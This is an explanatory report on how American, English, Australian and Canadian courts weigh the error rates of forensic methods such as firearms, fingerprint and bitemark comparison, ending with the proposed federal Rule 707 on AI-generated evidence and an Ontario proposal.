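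A 2023 amendment was meant to end this. The side offering an expert must now show the judge that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements. The committee that drafted the amendment added a note telling forensic experts who use subjective methods to avoid claiming complete certainty. It also said that judges "should (where possible) receive an estimate of the known or potential rate of error", based "where appropriate" on studies of how often the method is right. This is the closest federal law comes to PCAST's demand, but the two qualifications let a judge admit the testimony without an estimate.

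A judge who doubts a method can exclude it, admit it, or admit it with limits on what the expert may say. Appeals courts usually overturn that decision only if the judge abused their discretion, so two judges can decide the same question differently and both be upheld.

### Admitting a method because courts always have

New Jersey courts have admitted fingerprint evidence since at least 1914. When French Lee, the defendant in the New Jersey burglary case, challenged it in 2023, the trial judge relied on that history and on "numerous" federal rulings. Prosecutors had cited four federal appeals courts that found fingerprint comparison reliable. In one of those cases, *United States v. Herrera* (2013), the court compared matching a crime-scene print to an art expert's opinion on who painted an unsigned picture, and allowed the jury to hear the fingerprint evidence.

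If each court relies on the one before, a long line of rulings may rest on no more evidence than the first, which can be very little. Rabner, New Jersey's chief justice, noted that neither side had cited a published decision in which a New Jersey court examined fingerprint evidence in depth, and that it was unclear how far courts elsewhere had looked into its reliability.

Other courts give reasons beyond history. In 2025, Colorado's Court of Appeals upheld a murder conviction involving firearms comparison, reasoning that researchers had meaningfully tested the method, that it had been peer reviewed and that its error rate was low. The court also gave weight to the expert's admission that his conclusion was subjective and not based on any quantitative analysis. Another panel upheld a second murder conviction on similar grounds, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Supreme Court accepts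 cases about reliability of gun-to-bullet matching*. In February 2026, the state's supreme court agreed to hear both cases and consider whether and when juries may hear such evidence.

An expert's caveats make the testimony more honest, but they don't tell a juror how often such conclusions are wrong.

### Limiting what the expert may say

Some judges let the expert testify but forbid the word "match". A federal judge in New York imposed this limit on firearms evidence in *United States v. Shipp* (2019). In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington, D.C. allowed the examiner to say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. Federal judges in Massachusetts, Nebraska and New Jersey had put similar limits on handwriting experts around 2000. Massachusetts' highest court set a looser limit in 2011, allowing firearms examiners to state their conclusions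 with up to "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty".

These limits stop experts from overclaiming, but the strictest also keep jurors from hearing most of what the examiner found. In the second Ames study, a declared match between bullets was about 109 times as likely when they came from the same gun as when they came from different guns. Even if the true rate of false matches were ten times the published one, a match would still be about 11 times as likely. "Cannot be excluded" covers inconclusive answers as well as matches. Examiners failed to exclude about 97% of the same-gun sets and 66% of the different-gun sets, so a juror who takes the phrase literally should treat it as only about 1.5 times as likely if the gun is the right one.

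"Ballistic certainty" has the opposite fault, because it sounds precise but has no agreed meaning. In *Maryland Supreme Court Resists "Unqualified" Firearms-toolmark Testimony*, Kaye suggests that experts could instead testify about how strongly the marks support a conclusion, without saying whether the conclusion is true. That would be more useful to a juror than either formula, but an expert needs measured error rates to testify that way.

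### Maryland: no unqualified match

In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's supreme court voted four to three to reverse Kobina Abruquah's conviction in the shooting death of his roommate. A police examiner had testified that four bullets and a fragment came from Abruquah's revolver. According to Kaye, the court was the first state supreme court to hold unequivocally that an examiner may not link a bullet to a particular gun without some qualification. The ruling excluded less than is often thought, because examiners may still say that the marks on a bullet are consistent with a particular gun, and perhaps more if they add a suitable caveat, which the court didn't specify.

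Chief Justice Matthew Fader, who wrote for the majority, called the low false positive rates in the studies "by far the most persuasive piece of evidence" for admitting the testimony. But he wasn't convinced that those rates held in real cases, partly because of the inconclusive answers in the studies. Counting the inconclusive answers that leaned towards a match as false matches would raise the false positive rate for bullets in the second Ames study from 0.7% to about 10%.

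The dissenters argued that the trial judge had not abused his discretion by letting the examiner testify. Justice Steven Gould argued that examiners did far better than chance in the closed-set studies, where the right gun was always among the candidates. He also pointed out that the false positive rates in the two Ames studies stay low when inconclusive answers are dropped. Gould called it conjecture, unsupported by the record, that examiners answer "inconclusive" more often in tests than in casework.

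Gould was right about the record at the time. The Houston study published in 2025 gave the worry some support, though from only 11 examiners. Kaye separates two questions that help explain the split. Gould was mainly concerned with whether examiners can tell guns apart under test conditions, and the majority mainly with how often they err in casework. A court can side with Gould if it wants to know whether the method works at all, but it has reason to side with Fader if it wants to tell jurors how far to trust a match.

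### Oregon: excluded despite a low error rate

Oregon's Court of Appeals went further, for a different reason, in *State v. Adams* (Egan, 2025). It reversed Odell Adams's jury convictions for weapons and property offences because the state had not shown that the method used to match cartridge cases to a pistol was scientifically valid. Two examiners had concluded that cartridge cases from a 2018 shooting outside a nightclub came from a Taurus pistol. Police had found the pistol at a house where they believed Adams was living.

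The examiners had followed their professional association's method. An examiner first fires the suspect gun and compares the test shots with each other to learn its pattern. The examiner then compares a test shot with the cartridge case from the crime scene. The examiner declares a match if the two agree about as closely as the test shots did with each other, and more closely than any two items from different guns that the examiner has ever seen.

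The benchmark for the second question exists only in the examiner's memory. One of the Oregon examiners testified that everyone in the field develops "their own personal identification criteria". A colleague who checks the work and agrees may therefore have used a stricter or looser standard, and nobody can tell which. Egan accepted that examiners do better than chance and that the second Ames study had found false positive rates of around 2%, but held that a method can't be replicated if each person applies it differently.

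Much of this reasoning comes from Michael Mosman, a federal judge. In 2020, when Adams faced a separate federal charge, Mosman had excluded another examiner's testimony about the same gun. He imagined an academy that trains art experts. Its graduates use X-rays and carbon dating, publish in their own journal and wrongly condemn only 2% of genuine works. But they make the final decision by listening to an inner voice. Mosman thought such experts might well be right nearly all the time, but that they would not be practising science. The judges in *Herrera* had used almost the same comparison to justify admitting fingerprint evidence.

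Egan's standard differs from PCAST's. PCAST would accept a judgement that nobody can explain if enough good tests show how often it is right. PCAST also asks for a consistent procedure, a requirement Egan cited, but it accepted fingerprint comparison even though that too relies on each examiner's own threshold. Egan's reasoning would seem to threaten fingerprint evidence in Oregon as well, however low its error rate.

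The ruling leaves prosecutors another route, because Oregon courts can admit an expert's practical observations if jurors will recognise them as experience rather than science. Egan objected to presenting a private judgement with the authority of science. The case didn't decide whether an examiner who dropped the claim to scientific authority could testify.

Mosman also misread the error rate. He took a false positive rate of 2.2% to mean that about one case in 46 could end in a wrongful conviction, but the rate applies only to cases in which the suspect's gun is the wrong one. Suppose examiners reach a conclusion in 100 cases, recognise every right gun and wrongly match 2.2% of the others. If the suspect's gun is the right one in 80 of the cases, about one match in 180 will be false. If it is the right one in only 20, about one in 12 will be. To estimate the risk of a wrongful conviction,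 a judge also needs some idea of how often police bring in the wrong gun and what other evidence there is.

### New Jersey: a hearing first

In *State v. Lee* (June 2026), New Jersey's supreme court ruled unanimously that a trial judge should have held a hearing before admitting fingerprint evidence. The court neither accepted nor rejected fingerprint evidence itself. Five prints from a burgled restaurant were the only evidence directly linking Lee to the crimes. The defence had relied on the National Academies' 2009 report and PCAST's report but brought no witnesses, and the prosecutor said both sides had agreed that a full hearing wasn't necessary. Rabner, writing for the court, held that a hearing was needed anyway because the defence had raised legitimate questions that hadn't been settled by a century of use.

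New Jersey used the *Frye* test in criminal cases until 2023, when it adopted the *Daubert* factors. Methods approved under the old test stay approved unless the science behind them has changed. The state argued that nothing about fingerprint comparison had changed. Rabner in effect answered that the two reports' findings raised enough doubt to justify reexamining the method. The same argument would apply to most long-accepted forensic methods, since the reports covered many of them.

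Morgan Lewis' *NJ Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision on Reliability of Fingerprint Evidence* (2026) reports that the court appointed Carmen Messano, a retired appeals judge, to run the hearing. The law firm represented the Innocence Project, which had asked for such a hearing. Messano must decide whether the evidence meets the new test and, if so, whether courts should limit what examiners say or give jurors new instructions. Lee's conviction stands for now but will be overturned if the supreme court finds the evidence unreliable.

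The court noted that PCAST had found fingerprint comparison valid, but with a false positive rate higher than many jurors would expect. Researchers have since published stronger evidence, including the 2025 study by Hicklin and colleagues. New limits or instructions therefore seem more likely than a ban. An instruction giving jurors the measured error rates would come close to what PCAST recommended.

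### How much the error rates mattered

In these cases, courts' decisions to admit or exclude a method have not closely followed its error rate. In the firearms cases, a court in Colorado counted a false positive rate of 1% to 2% in favour of the evidence, a court in Maryland found it promising but unproven, and Judge Mosman counted it against the evidence, while also writing that firearms comparison "has a very low rate of error". Neither *Daubert* nor Rule 702 sets a maximum error rate, so a judge who is given a rate must still decide whether it is low enough.

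Courts distrust the polygraph, or lie detector, although researchers have measured its accuracy many times. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman wanted to tell a court-martial that he had passed a polygraph test in which he denied using drugs. A military rule banned all polygraph evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 8–1, partly because estimates of the test's accuracy ranged from about 87% to little better than a coin toss. Four of the justices also worried that polygraph evidence would replace the jury's own judgment of who is telling the truth.

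American courts admitted bitemark analysis for decades, although the studies that PCAST later reviewed typically found false positive rates above 10%. At Steven Chaney's murder trial in Texas in 1987, a dentist testified that there was only a "one to a million" chance that anyone else had left the mark on the victim. No study supported that figure. Texas' highest criminal court declared Chaney innocent in 2018, after he had spent 28 years in prison. The National Academies think bitemark and handwriting comparison are slowly falling out of use, but expect courts to keep seeing them in appeals by people already convicted.

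Courts remain divided on handwriting comparison. A federal appeals court accepted it as specialised knowledge in 2018, while judges in Ohio and New York have excluded particular experts as unqualified. In a 2015 case without a jury, the judge doubted the expert's qualifications but admitted the testimony and gave it "little weight". That is harder to do with a jury, which is one reason the choice between weight and admissibility matters.

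Familiarity is a better predictor than measured accuracy of how courts treat these methods. Courts admitted fingerprint, handwriting and bitemark evidence before anyone had properly tested the methods, then cited those decisions in later cases. The court in *Frye* excluded polygraph evidence the first time it was offered, and no similar line of favorable decisions followed.

Error rates have had more influence since 2016, mostly on whether judges take a challenge seriously and what experts may say. Lee's lawyers cited PCAST's upper bounds when they challenged the fingerprint evidence. In Maryland, the majority might well have ruled the other way if it had trusted the published rates. A good error rate seems to help a method stay in court, but courts have seldom excluded a familiar method just because it lacked one.

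### England, Australia and Canada

English judges have been more willing than American ones to admit expert judgement without numbers. In *R v Atkins* (2009), an expert compared a suspect's face with images from a security camera. No database showed how common the shared features were, but the Court of Appeal allowed an opinion on their significance as long as the jury knew it was based on experience. In *R v T* (2010), the same court quashed a murder conviction because a footwear expert had weighed the evidence with an undisclosed formula and the data behind it were too uncertain. After these rulings, an expert who gave no figure could fare better in an English court than one who gave a poorly supported figure.

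The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed a statutory reliability test in 2011, but the government declined to legislate. Since 2014, practice directions for the criminal courts have instead listed factors for judges to consider, including whether an expert has taken proper account of the margin of uncertainty in the results. Like the American list, this one leaves the decision to the judge.

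In most of Australia, legislation lets experts give opinions based on "specialised knowledge" from training, study or experience, and doesn't mention reliability. In *R v Tang* (2006), an appeals court in New South Wales refused to read a reliability test into those words. The High Court can still exclude weak evidence on other grounds. In *Honeysett v The Queen* (2014), it rejected an anatomist's comparison of a defendant's body with a robber's on video, because the opinion was based on his subjective impression of the images rather than his knowledge of anatomy. This objection is close to Egan's in Oregon, and neither was about the error rate.

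In 2000, Canada's Supreme Court adopted factors like *Daubert*'s for assessing novel science. In *R v Trochym* (2007), it held that a technique can be challenged again even after long use, and excluded evidence a witness gave after hypnosis. Sara Gordon, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, argues that Canadian courts still trust several police methods too readily. *Evidence courts rely on in crime investigation may not be as accurate* (CityNews, 2026) describes her research on firearms comparison, bloodstain patterns and drug-detection dogs. In one study, analysts classified bloodstain patterns correctly 70% of the time on hard surfaces and 62% of the time on fabric.

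CityNews reported that investigators in one test misidentified bullets 37% of the time, many times the rate in the Ames studies. The figure may come from the troubled 2023 proficiency test, which had the same false positive rate when inconclusive answers were excluded. If so, it is weak evidence of the error rate in ordinary casework.

The other figure is an Australian finding that nearly 75% of police dogs' alerts were unfounded. As with any test for something rare, most alerts can be false even if the dog is good. If 1% of people carry drugs, a dog that detects 90% of them and wrongly alerts to 3% of everyone else will be wrong in 77% of its alerts. A court deciding whether an alert justifies a search needs to know what share of alerts are wrong.

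### A proposed rule for AI evidence

An expert witness who relies on an AI system has to show under Rule 702 that the system is reliable. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a non-expert presents the output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, which no rule squarely prevents.

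The committee of judges and lawyers that advises on the federal evidence rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The first draft would have required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the same standards as expert testimony. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) reports that two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed. Trial lawyers feared that the draft would cover routine evidence such as location data and security footage. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the experts.

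In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to put it forward yet. The new text, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine output and would require the side offering the evidence to give notice. That side would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

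The explanatory note to the draft lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the people in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce its output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the other side has been told enough about how it works.

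The committee also considered machine systems that nobody can explain. Under the draft, a judge should usually find such a system unreliable, but the side offering it could overcome this by having an expert describe its training and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. PCAST took the same position on subjective methods. Egan's position was the reverse: in Oregon, a low error rate couldn't make up for an examiner's unexplained judgement.

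Suppose a company offered an LLM judge's verdicts as evidence in court that only 2% of its chatbot's replies were harmful. Under the draft, the company would need to show that the LLM judge had been accurate on similar replies, preferably in tests run by someone else. A good result on a public benchmark might not be enough. Dellefave (2026), a litigator who summarised the National Academies' new guidance for judges on AI, similarly notes that an error rate measured on a national population may not hold for the local population in a case. The draft doesn't define a "low" error rate, so judges would probably disagree about what counts as low, as they have with firearms evidence.

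The rule may never take effect. Invited specialists at an October 2026 meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The draft's definition does little to help because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which could include a spreadsheet. By November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

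Ontario is closer to having its own rules for civil cases. A committee there has sent the province's attorney general a proposal that would require parties to disclose which AI system they used, how its developers trained it and what prompts they gave it. The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), written by a member of the group that drafted the proposal, says it would regulate AI-generated evidence rather than restrict it, and would let judges assess reliability case by case. An opponent could use the disclosed prompt to rerun an LLM judge on answers with known labels and measure its error rate, provided the same model was still available.
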